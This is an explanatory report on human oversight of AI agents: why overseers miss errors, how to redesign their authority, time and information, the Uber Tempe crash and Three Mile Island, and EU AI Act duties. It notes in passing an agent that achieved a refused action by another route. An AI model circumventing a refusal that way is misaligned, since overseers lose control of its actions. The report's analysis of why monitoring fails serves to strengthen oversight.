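| Strain | Catches rise over weeks as strain eases | Catches rise as pressure eases | Little change, or fewer catches if incidents add to the load |
| Automation bias | No change | Little change unless she looks for independent evidence | Catches rise once she has seen the agent fail |
| Rare errors and vigilance | No change | Little change, and fewer catches if it means a longer watch | Catches and false refusals both rise |
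| Saving effort | Catches rise if refusals now achieve more | Catches rise because checking costs her less | Catches rise because checking pays off more often |

Saving effort and automation bias best fit the evidence on AI agents so far. Saving effort explains the difference between plans and commands, and the behavior of the testers who had nothing to lose. It explains less well why some participants missed defects yet felt confident, since someone who knowingly skips a check should doubt the result. Automation bias, or misplaced trust in the agent, explains their confidence better. The rarity of harmful actions probably also contributes in real jobs, where such actions are much rarer than in most experiments. Strain has the least direct support, partly because none of these studies measured it over weeks.

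### An experiment that could separate them

Varying blame would separate strain from effort-saving better than varying authority, because both explanations predict that more authority would improve oversight. Two groups of overseers would review the same requests with the same information, time, power to refuse, and bonus for each planted error they caught. One group would also be blamed for some errors that nobody could have detected from the information available. If strain harms oversight, that group should become more anxious and then catch fewer of the detectable errors. The other explanations predict no difference, because the unfair blame would not change how much effort a check takes or what it can find.

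The bonus matters because blame for unavoidable errors can also discourage people. An overseer who expects to be punished whatever she does may stop trying even if she isn't strained. Researchers would therefore have to ask overseers about exhaustion, worry and motivation every day. If catch rates fell before strain increased, strain could not have caused the fall.

Other groups would help to separate the remaining explanations:

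- One group would get twice as long for each request, with no change in the number of requests or the length of the shift.
- Another would see planted errors in 10% of requests instead of 1%.
- A third would see the same actions without any sign that an agent had recommended them, which should help mainly if automation bias is to blame.

The higher error rate should raise the catch rate both for people who save effort and for people affected by rarity, so a higher catch rate alone wouldn't distinguish them. Time per item may help. Someone who saves effort should spend longer on each request when errors become common. Someone who is reluctant to call doubtful cases harmful may spend as long as before but refuse more requests, so her false refusals would rise while her d′ hardly changed.

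Epping and colleagues tried something similar on a medical labelling platform. They kept the share of cancerous cells in the unlabelled images at 20%. They changed only the share in the practice images, on which people received feedback, setting it at either 20% or 50%. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half the practice images were cancerous. An employer could do the same with practice requests without changing the real ones.

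Such an experiment would take a lot of reviewing time because planted errors have to stay rare. To detect an increase in the catch rate from 14% to 24% with the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 240 planted errors in each group. An overseer who reviews 120 requests a day, 1% of them planted errors, would see an average of 1.2 planted errors a day. Each group would therefore need about 200 working days, or 20 overseers for ten days each. The actual requirement would be higher because decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other. Ten days may also be too short for strain to develop.

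### Losing the skill to check

All four explanations assume that the overseer could find the error if she examined the request properly. That may stop being true over the years as she loses practice, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983. The failures left for people to handle are also likely to be unusual. Wu and colleagues conclude that as coding agents become more reliable, the people who supervise them get less practice at catching the failures that remain.

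In the experiment with silent defects, beginners in Python resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience delegating work to AI agents made no detectable difference. The top and bottom groups had only six or seven people each, and because the figures compare different people, they do not show that anyone's skill had declined. But one of the people interviewed beforehand said "my coding skills are getting rusty" because AI now wrote everything.

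More authority or a lighter workload would not restore a lost skill. An employer could detect the loss with a method Reid and colleagues suggest for testing oversight, in which reviewers judge some cases with plenty of time and others under normal working conditions. Suppose a team catches 80% of planted errors when unhurried and 50% on an ordinary shift. If the figures a year later are 80% and 30%, the reviewers can still recognise the errors, and the employer should look for the cause in their workload or attention. If they are 50% and 30%, the team has lost much of its ability to recognise errors, and more time would raise its catch rate to only 50%.

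## Redesigning the job to give overseers authority, time and information

No employer appears to have tested whether AI overseers given more latitude catch more errors than those given less. The closest field evidence is more than thirty years old and comes from factories, where operators of automated machines had a similar job. They watched equipment that mostly ran by itself and acted when it went wrong.

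### Machine operators who fixed faults themselves

Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990), in *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, studied operators of computer-controlled assembly machines whose jobs changed from "specialist control" to "operator control". Under specialist control, the more common arrangement, operators ran and monitored the machines and left problems to specialists such as engineers. Under operator control, they dealt with most problems themselves. After the change, downtime fell, especially on "high-variance" systems, where more tends to go wrong. Operators also found the work itself more satisfying and felt under less pressure, although their responsibilities had grown.

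A later analysis used data from a redesign in which operators had learned basic maintenance and fault correction. It clearly supported the explanation that operators were using their old and new knowledge to prevent faults, over the more obvious explanation that they no longer had to wait for an engineer. To see the difference, suppose a machine stops ten times a week for 30 minutes each time, or 300 minutes in all. If operators save ten minutes of waiting at each stop, the machine still stops ten times but loses only 200 minutes. If they learn to prevent faults, it might stop six times for 30 minutes and lose 180.

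This result fits Karasek's prediction about learning in active jobs better than his prediction about strain. According to the five-step argument, latitude improves oversight by easing strain or restoring effort. Wall's operators did feel less pressure, but the later analysis attributes their better performance to skill.

In another factory, giving operators more authority and responsibility for handling faults did not improve performance as managers had expected. Investigators suspected that the operators were getting too little feedback, so they arranged for them to get prompt, specific information about faults they could have corrected. Operators then called engineers less and less often, and the machines ran for more of the time. Operators reported no change in motivation, but they shared more knowledge and thought expensive mistakes less likely.

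Parker and Grote (2020), in *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond*, attribute results like Wall's to where decisions are made. People close to a disturbance can deal with it immediately, without referring it up the hierarchy. This advantage should be greatest where work is unpredictable. By the same reasoning, an overseer needs more freedom when an agent repairs live systems than when it issues routine refunds.

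The comparison with factories has limits. Machine stoppages are obvious and happen often enough for operators to learn from them, while an agent's serious errors are often hard to notice or too rare to learn from. Wall's operators also repaired the fault, rather than just approving or refusing. An overseer who can revise an agent's rules after a mistake is in a similar position, but one who can only click "no" has gained much less.

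### Reviews of changes that gave workers more control

Research on other jobs cautiously supports such changes. *How effective are organizational-level interventions in improving the psychosocial work environment* (Aust, Møller and colleagues, 2023) summarises 52 systematic reviews covering 957 studies. Four of the reviews, covering 51 studies, examined giving workers more influence over their tasks or how work is organised. Aust and colleagues found moderate-quality evidence that more control can improve health. Some studies found no benefit, perhaps partly because employers had not fully carried out the changes. In one of the four reviews, 11 of the 18 studies found some health benefit, but none of the 18 assigned workers at random.

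Changes also seemed more likely to help when employers meant them to improve workers' well-being, while changes made for economic reasons tended to harm health. Many employers adopt AI agents to save money or produce more, so an oversight job designed around those goals may not bring the same benefits, even if the job description includes more autonomy. The strongest evidence was about workers' influence over their hours, which improves work-life balance but gives an overseer no more power over an agent.

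The evidence on performance is somewhat better. *How work redesign interventions affect performance* (2019) reviewed 55 studies of redesigns led by managers. Of these, 39 found a positive effect, 14 found mixed effects and two found a negative effect. Most had a comparison group, but few tested why performance had improved, and only three confirmed that changes in the job itself accounted for the gain.

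One of those three took place in a call centre, where employees spent two days discussing problems with their work and developing solutions. Afterwards they reported more control and feedback, which partly explained why their supervisors rated their performance more highly. In one of the two failures, productivity fell after employees were given more responsibility for scheduling their work. They may not have wanted the responsibility, or the change may have been too small to help. In the other, workers in self-managing groups were absent more and left more often than those in traditional jobs, although their work seemed to have improved. The researchers suspected outside causes, including how far people had to travel.

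*Job design, employment practices and well-being*, a review of 33 intervention studies, found inconsistent evidence that better job design improves well-being. The more promising changes combined redesign with training, taught workers to improve their own jobs, or altered several employment practices together. This is consistent with the factory case, where giving workers authority helped only once feedback was available. It also suggests that giving an overseer a stop button is unlikely to achieve much if her training, workload and appraisal stay the same.

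These studies don't show how many AI errors a redesigned job would prevent. Their performance measures ranged from sales to supervisors' ratings, and a person can improve on either without getting better at noticing a machine's rare mistakes.

### Authority: a right to stop the agent

Toyota gives its assembly-line workers authority through a pull cord. A worker who notices a problem pulls the cord, and a team leader comes to help. If they cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station, the line stops. The worker does not have to prove that the defect is serious before pulling the cord.

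An overseer could have a similar right to halt an agent as soon as she has a reasonable doubt. Someone with the necessary knowledge would then have to respond, and the agent would stay stopped until that person or the overseer decided what to do. The halt should normally affect only one agent or task, because the overseer will hesitate to use it over a suspicious file if it shuts down every agent in the company.

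The refusal also has to stop the agent from doing the same thing by another route, as the practitioner's agent did. If an overseer refuses to let an agent delete a customer folder, the software should remove the agent's ability to delete that folder by any means, not just reject one command.

A formal right to refuse does little good if using it damages a person's career, as it could at naviHealth. Employers who want overseers to use that right should drop targets for agreeing with the AI and count a refused request as completed work.

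It should also judge refusals by what the overseer knew at the time. Suppose she refuses 20 actions, each of which had a 10% chance of causing serious damage. On average, 18 would have caused none. A rule that protects her only when the action would have caused serious damage would leave her unprotected for those 18 refusals, even if she was right to refuse all 20.

Overseers should face blame for needless delays as well as for incidents, roughly in proportion to the damage each does. An overseer who expects no blame for delays will refuse at the slightest risk. If her appraisal treats a delay as being as bad as an incident, however, she can protect herself by approving anything with less than a 50% chance of harm.

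### Time: fewer decisions, each worth making

In the earlier example, an overseer received 120 requests a day and had time to check only 48 of them at ten minutes each. If her employer cuts the number to 40, checking them all takes 400 of her 480 minutes and leaves 80 for breaks, questions and other work. The table shows how easily those 80 minutes can disappear.

| Working day | Minutes needed | Share she can check |
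|---|---|---|
| 120 requests, ten minutes each | 1,200 | 40% |
| 40 requests, ten minutes each | 400 | 100% |
| 40 requests, a quarter of which need a second check | 500 | 96% |
| 40 larger requests, 15 minutes each | 600 | 80% |
| Twice as many agents, 80 requests in all | 800 | 60% |

One way to get from 120 requests to 40 is to have her approve plans instead of single actions. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, perhaps partly because a plan shows what a group of actions is meant to achieve. But if each plan takes 15 minutes to understand, she can't review 40 in a day. Approving a plan also protects nobody if the agent then departs from it, so the software would have to limit the agent to the actions the plan needs and require new approval for anything else.

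Her employer could also sort actions by how much damage they could do and how easy they are to reverse. An agent might edit a draft without asking, because the earlier version can be restored. It should ask first before emailing 10,000 customers, because nobody can recall the message. Reversibility can change during a task. Deleting a folder is easy to undo while a backup exists, but the deletion becomes permanent once the agent deletes the backup too.

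Sorting actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from a combination of them, such as the disclosure of invoice rows in the experiment with the auditor's report. The sorting rule therefore has to be based on what has already happened in the task as well as the next command.

Sorting also has to be accurate enough to justify the checks it removes. Suppose 40 of the 120 requests go to the overseer, who catches every harmful one she checks, and the other 80 proceed automatically. If the 40 include 80% of the harmful requests, she catches 80% overall, twice the 40% she could expect from checking 48 at random. If the sorting is no better than chance, she can expect to catch only 33%, which is less than before.

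Automated checks could handle many routine actions. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, while human testers caught 13.6%. Even allowing for the company's interest in the result, the gap is very large. If a reviewer then caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands the check missed, the combined catch rate would rise only to about 90.5%.

Having the overseer recheck every action is therefore a poor use of her time. It would also worsen the problem of rare errors, because only about one in 900 of the actions reaching her would be dangerous. She could contribute more by judging what the check cannot, such as whether a permitted action is what the customer wanted. Somebody would also have to release the harmless actions that the check blocks by mistake.

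None of these savings will last without a limit on the load. A simple formula gives one:

maximum requests a day = minutes available for checking ÷ [minutes per check × (1 + share needing a second check)]

If an overseer has 420 minutes a day for checking, each check takes ten minutes and a quarter of the requests need a second check, each request takes 12.5 minutes on average and she can handle 33 a day. When the queue reaches that number, the remaining agents should wait or go to another overseer. Without this limit, an employer who removes 80 checks a day from her workload may give her more agents to oversee.

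### Information: what happened and what her decision changed

The trace that helped people in the experiment with the auditor's report was short and showed the agent's earlier steps next to the user's restriction. Good traces may have to differ from task to task, because the plot of leg movements that worked in the fruit-fly laboratory would not help someone checking refunds.

An overseer also needs to learn what happened after she intervened. The factory operators improved when they found out which faults they could have corrected. An overseer gets less of this information because a refused action does no visible harm. Her employer could sometimes provide it by running the refused action on a copy of the system. If the copy loses a database, she and her manager know the refusal was worthwhile. If nothing happens, she learns that similar requests may be safe. This would address part of both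 the reward problem and the information problem, though nobody appears to have tested it with overseers.

Planted errors could serve the same purpose if someone promptly explained each error she missed, so that she learned what to look for. But if her manager used the results mainly to rank overseers for dismissal, the exercise might increase her stress more than it improved her skill.

### Workshops with people who oversaw an AI grader

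More information and freedom do not automatically make a job clear or interesting. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 people who had experience grading in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 answers, about 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what they needed and designed paper versions of a better interface.

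Most of them started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They had a sample solution and access to every answer, but not enough time to read them all. They later described this approach as inefficient, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless. Looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or checking students who had narrowly failed seemed more promising. Some participants also considered choosing the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which would make the work more pleasant but could leave the worst errors unexamined.

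One participant focused on answers the AI had given full marks, which seemed efficient but made him feel he was harming students whenever he took points away. Another looked for students who might fail because of an AI error and had a better experience. If overseers generally prefer corrections that help people, they may catch unfairly low marks and miss unfairly high ones, even when the job feels meaningful.

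Faas and colleagues developed 12 considerations for designers of oversight interfaces by combining the workshop findings with SMART, a general model of good work design. SMART stands for stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable work.

| Characteristic | What designers should consider | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; meaningful oversight | A separate area for borderline grades |
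| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding the overseer's role; feedback | The AI's average certainty for each exercise |
| Autonomous | Choice of timing; choice of method | Saving a test for later; sorting and grouping tests |
| Relational | Relationships with peers, with people affected and with the AI | Sharing unusual answers with other overseers |
| Tolerable | A manageable load; a clear division of tasks between person and AI | Summary figures that show where to spend effort |

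In the model, mastery and autonomy are closest to an overseer's freedom to act. Understanding the AI and getting feedback give overseers information, and choosing when to review can give them time. But the model also covers boredom and isolation, which could still affect an overseer with complete authority.

Because the considerations can conflict, Faas and colleagues do not present them as rules. Showing overseers how many cases they have not reviewed gives them feedback, but it may overwhelm them or tempt them to review everything. Bringing them closer to the people affected may make the work more meaningful but the responsibility harder to bear. A friendly, human-like AI might make the job less lonely, but its mistakes might be easier to overlook.

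Some groups chose to limit their own control over grades by removing the button for accepting each one, and one group separated finding errors from correcting them, because direct control drew people back into doing the AI's job. These ideas came from paper prototypes, and the workshops did not measure whether they led anyone to catch more errors.

### Three months with eight tutors

A later study put several of these ideas into practice. Eight tutors reviewed an AI learning assistant in a university statistics course with 159 students. Each had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The students produced 2,493 interactions over the lecture period, so the tutors could skip most of them.

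In the ninth week, Faas and colleagues introduced six changes. Tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share interesting ones with other tutors and message students. They also received comments on their feedback. The researchers revised the assistant's instructions once to reflect problems the tutors had identified, mainly telling it to keep its explanations short and give less away in its hints.

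The filter made the work less monotonous because tutors could look for conversations that interested them. Sharing gave them a sense of community, although in the questionnaires all but one rated the task as sociable as before or less so. Perhaps the new features made them notice what was still missing. Ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors. These changes are encouraging, but the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and a group of eight is too small for statistical tests.

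The tutors still did not know whether their comments made a difference, because their feedback had altered the assistant only once. The lecturer had wanted to assess the quality of the feedback before letting it change what students saw. That was a reasonable precaution, but one tutor called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Faas and colleagues conclude that the fault lay in how the oversight worked and that no interface could repair it.

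The tutors rated their autonomy highly throughout. They could choose which conversations to read and how to judge them, but they had little power over what the assistant did next. A survey covering only their freedom to choose their methods would have missed this. The lecturer could have given them more power by accepting or rejecting their suggestions every week, explaining the decisions and showing them how the assistant's answers changed.

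The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One noticed a problem in one chat and the opposite problem in another, and several wanted common guidance so that their feedback would be fair. An interface can show overseers where they disagree, but somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. Otherwise, overseers with wide discretion can still push the system in opposite directions.

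### Keeping attention and skill

Mitchell and colleagues propose "cognitive scaffolding", a combination of changes by the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Builders should add friction at strategic points and design interfaces that help overseers keep track of the situation, or catch up after looking away. Organisations should train overseers to notice their own fatigue, rotate them before their attention suffers and give them ways to preserve their expertise.

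The argument for friction, such as a pause or a question before a serious action, is that people handle routine decisions quickly, by habit, and do not easily switch to deliberate thinking in the middle of a task. Friction might prompt the switch, but it also takes up the overseer's time. A ten-second pause before each of 120 daily approvals adds up to 20 minutes, enough for two real checks, and people would probably learn to wait without thinking. Pausing only before three irreversible actions takes half a minute and may still stand out.

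Rotating overseers to a different agent every hour may keep them more alert but leave them knowing less about each project. For tasks that depend on context, it may be better for overseers to alternate between oversight and other work on the same project. For example, someone overseeing an agent that handles refunds could process some refunds themselves. This would break up the monitoring and keep them in practice for when the agent fails, though refunds would take a little longer.

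Mitchell and colleagues also warn that poor oversight could feed back into the agents through training. If a company treats users' approvals as evidence of good behaviour, the next version may learn to repeat a mistake that users approved without reading. Builders therefore have their own reason to record whether a user had the chance to examine an action before approving it.

### When overseers' corrections make results worse

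The main objection to these changes is that an overseer with more discretion may use it badly. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 950 right. If an overseer reverses 20 of the wrong decisions and 40 of the right ones, accuracy falls from 95% to 93%. If both kinds of error matter equally, she improves the result only when more than half of the decisions she reverses were wrong.

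People often fall short of that standard when they overrule predictive systems. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that used job tests for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average.

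These results are a serious warning against assuming that human judgement always improves decisions. But the other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked and to overreact less to striking events. So discretion can help when the overseer has information the system lacks, as the loan officers had about some customers' bankruptcies.

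Much of the work of overseeing agents also differs from bail and hiring because an overseer who stops an agent may only delay it, whereas a judge or manager replaces one decision with another. If one request in 100 were harmful, and overseers refused harmful and harmless requests at the same rates as the people with the fullest display in the permission experiment, only 5% of their refusals would be correct. Refusing would still be worthwhile if a harmful action did more than about 18 times as much damage as a needless refusal. That is almost certainly true of a deleted customer database, but not of a badly formatted report.

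This suggests separating the power to stop an agent from the power to replace its decision. An overseer with a poor record of corrections might keep the right to halt the agent while a more experienced colleague decides what to do next. Halting would still cause delays, but she could no longer change a correct payment into a wrong one. In the drone experiment too, people with six options initially did worse than people with two, so beginners may do better with a few good options than with many.

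The evidence supports different changes in different situations, although the rules below are inferences from it.

| Situation | Change to the overseer's latitude | Example |
|---|---|---|
| She has relevant information that the agent lacks, and time to use it | Widen it | Let a loan officer add the reason for a bankruptcy and reopen the decision |
| Her corrections do worse than the agent's decisions | Narrow the power to substitute, and keep the power to stop | Send disputed payments to a specialist |
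| The agent acts faster than she can check | Move it to an earlier stage | Let her set spending limits and approve the plan |

Before narrowing an overseer's discretion, an employer has to know how good her corrections are. Besides planting errors for her to catch, it could have experts compare her decisions with the agent's in a random sample of her reversals, without telling them which decision was the agent's. Poor results may have a cause the employer can remove. If she corrects well when unhurried but badly on an ordinary shift, she needs more time, and taking away her authority would not fix the overload.

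Often the only way to control a fast agent is to set limits before it starts work. If checking an action takes ten minutes and the overseer has 30 seconds to veto it, a better veto button will not help. The overseer could instead decide in advance which folders the agent may open, how much it may spend and which actions it may never take. Based on the Financial Times's account of the Amazon outage, a rule against deleting a live environment would have worked without anyone having to react in time. Whoever sets such limits needs the authority to refuse a risky configuration before work begins, which the developers whose agents ran under another team's settings did not have.

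Faas and colleagues expect setting limits in advance to be more varied work than watching an agent, but they note that nobody has yet studied this form of oversight empirically. Such limits can also miss problems, because people cannot list every route an agent might take to its goal. Some tasks will combine high speed, irreversible effects and failures that nobody can foresee. No arrangement of screens, breaks or approval rights gives an overseer control over such tasks, so the employer must either keep the agent away from them or run it without effective human oversight.

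## Who should answer when an overseer cannot be given control

An employer that runs an agent nobody can control may still give somebody the title of overseer. If the agent does harm, her name is in the log, and that is where customers, managers and prosecutors are likely to look first. The argument against blaming her has five parts:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had enough control to change it, and knew or could have known enough to see that they should.
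2. This overseer lacked the control, the knowledge or both.
3. She therefore does not deserve blame for the outcome.
4. Other people decided how many agents she would watch, how long she would have for each check and what her screen would show. They could have decided differently, and they knew or should have known what might happen.
5. They therefore deserve the blame.

The idea behind the opening premise is at least as old as Aristotle, who held that force and ignorance can excuse what a person does. These excuses have limits. An overseer who ignores a clear warning on her screen could have known about the danger. A person may also have had control earlier. A driver who falls asleep has no control of the car when it crashes, but she may have had a choice about setting out tired.

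Blaming the people who designed the overseer's job requires separate evidence that they were at fault, even if the overseer was not. If an agent fails in a way that surprises even engineers who tested it carefully, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Somebody may still have to compensate the victims, since legal liability does not always depend on blame.

### Three Mile Island

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails. This protects the technology but harms the operator. Companies may arrange this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident.

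One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, and backup pumps started. But a relief valve opened and jammed, so cooling water drained away. The backup water could not get through because a worker had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed its position. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps. The core went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of it melted.

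The operators had plenty of control in the sense that they could override the safety system, and they made the accident worse by doing so. But they did not know the level of cooling water. No instrument showed it directly, so they inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Yet within two weeks the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission recognised problems throughout the system but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

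Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident, but objects that the public account focused on the operators and neglected the designers, managers and regulators. This can happen to operators who deserve some of the blame as well as to those who deserve none, so calling an operator a moral crumple zone does not settle whether they were innocent.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport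 accidents. The NTSB determines causes but does not assign blame.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept switching its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded her earlier positions each time. It was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never predicted her path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm. After that second, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe. It sounded an alarm about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

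Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards it. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again one second before. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, questions whether anyone can reasonably expect a driver to respond instantly, but on the NTSB's figures, Vasquez would have had seconds to react if she had been watching the road.

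The NTSB concluded that people are also very poor at monitoring automation for failures. The lawyer Nanda Min Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, treats Vasquez's behaviour as an example of attention fading during long monitoring. But she started streaming the show at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that trip cannot explain why she did. Boredom on earlier trips might explain it, since she had already completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself.

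Uber had more ways to prevent the crash than she did:

- It switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash. Its braking avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly.
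- Until the autumn of 2017 each car carried two operators. Uber then reduced this to one, which allowed it to run more cars.
- It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely checked the recordings. The few checks it made in the 11 months to February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

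Suppose an operator misses every hazard that arises while she is looking down, which is 34% of the time. A backup that prevents 85% of the resulting collisions, as Volvo's did in the simulation, would cut the share of hazards ending in a collision from 34% to about 5%. The calculation is rough, because many short glances do no harm, but it shows how much Uber could have reduced collisions without changing anything about the driver. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

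The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited where Herzberg crossed and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

Prosecutors treated Uber and Vasquez very differently. In March 2019 a county attorney cleared Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). The attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" and, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019), gave no further reasons. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been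 looking at work messages on a second phone and that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a colleague, but the prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

The argument against blaming the overseer applies only partly to Vasquez. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she had a clear view of the danger and a working brake, and she had chosen to play a TV show. But the claims about designers fit Uber well, because the company knew that operators used their phones and it had the means to check on them. Whether that was a crime is a separate question. The case therefore supports Elish's concern about how blame is distributed more than it supports any claim that the driver was innocent.

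### What an overseer can fairly answer for

An overseer who could have refused the job takes on duties by accepting it, and Vasquez's included staying off her phone. But people can accept only the conditions they know about. Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017 and began training for a two-person car, and the company made her a sole operator that October. An overseer whose employer doubles her number of agents has likewise ended up in a job she did not apply for. Accepting a job also does not make an impossible task possible. An overseer who agrees to check 120 requests a day when she has time for 48 may deserve blame for agreeing, or for not warning her manager, but not for missing a harmful request that she had no time to open.

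Most overseers keep some control, and they should answer for how they use it. If the harmful request was among the 48 she opened, and she approved it without reading it, the size of her queue is a poor excuse. Her employer may still be at fault for the queue, and her carelessness does not lessen the employer's moral blame. Compensation is different, because a court may have to divide the damages between them.

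Employers may also worry that nobody will take care unless a named person answers for the decision. Expecting to explain a decision can sharpen attention when people have the means to act. But the named person could be the manager who decides how many agents each overseer handles. Making the organisation pay for losses also gives the people who control its budget a reason to take care. Suppose a second overseer would cost a company £60,000 a year and cut the annual chance of a £2 million loss from 10% to 5%. If the company has to pay for the loss, hiring her would reduce its losses by an average of £100,000 a year, so it should hire her. If it can instead avoid paying by dismissing the first overseer and spending £10,000 on a replacement, the second overseer would save it an average of only £500 a year.

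Professionals already answer for tools they do not fully understand. Few doctors could explain the physics of a scanner in detail, yet they remain responsible for the diagnosis. This is a good reason not to set the knowledge condition too high. An overseer needs some way of telling when an agent is likely to be wrong, and something she can do about it, but she does not need to know how it works internally. Doctors usually meet both needs, because they know a test's error rate and can order another test. They also answer only for taking reasonable care, not for every bad result.

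Htin describes a case where those conditions are absent. A hospital uses AI to find tumours from image patterns that humans cannot see, then asks a clinician to verify the result. She cannot do this by examining the image more closely, so unless she can order an independent test, such as a biopsy, her signature exposes her to blame without making the diagnosis more reliable.

In many legal systems, an employer has to pay for harm its employees cause at work, but normally only if the employee was careless. If the overseer did everything she had time to do, an injured customer has to base a claim on the company's own decisions, such as its staffing, the permissions it gave the agent or its choice to run the agent at all. If that claim is hard to prove, the customer has a reason to argue that the overseer was careless, even when the people who made those decisions were at fault.

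### What employers must do under current law

The European Union's AI Act addresses overseers' working conditions, but only for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, disregard its output and stop it. *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires the organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

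These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. An agent that rejects job applicants would probably come under the earlier date, while one that edits a company's own software would usually fall outside the high-risk rules.

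The July regulation did not rewrite either article, but it allowed the European Commission to limit Article 14 for some AI built into products, where product-safety law protects people at least as well. This power does not extend to Article 26. The regulation also softened a general training duty that covers all AI systems. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

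Of the three parts of an overseer's latitude, the two articles cover authority and information better than time. Article 26 does not mention time. A regulator could reasonably treat time as part of "necessary support", but an employer could read the phrase to mean only a manual and a telephone number. The article leaves employers free to organise their own resources, which may make the narrower reading easier to defend.

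Employers must already protect workers from stress, whether or not an AI system is high-risk, and Article 26 leaves other duties in place. The European Union's 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work requires employers to assess risks and adapt work to the individual, with particular attention to monotonous work and work at a pace set in advance, both of which could describe an overseer's job. In Britain, employers must assess the risk of work-related stress and act on what they find. The regulator's standards cover demands, control and clarity of role, which is close to Karasek's model. Australia's model rules explicitly require employers to manage psychosocial hazards, including those arising from how work is designed.

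These duties protect the overseer more than the people her decisions affect. An employer could meet them by giving her a short queue, regular breaks and a sympathetic manager, and still show her only the agent's own summary of its actions. She would be under less stress, but no more able to spot an error that the summary left out.

### Rules that make weak systems look safe

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that they take people's ability to oversee algorithms for granted. He argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, he argues, the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, give a false sense of security, and let agencies and suppliers avoid accountability.

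Suppose an algorithm gets 5% of benefit claims wrong. If officials assume that a human reviewer will catch 90% of the errors, they expect a final error rate of 0.5% and approve the algorithm. If the reviewer actually catches 10%, the rate is 4.5%, nine times what they expected. They might have rejected the algorithm if nobody had promised them a reviewer.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

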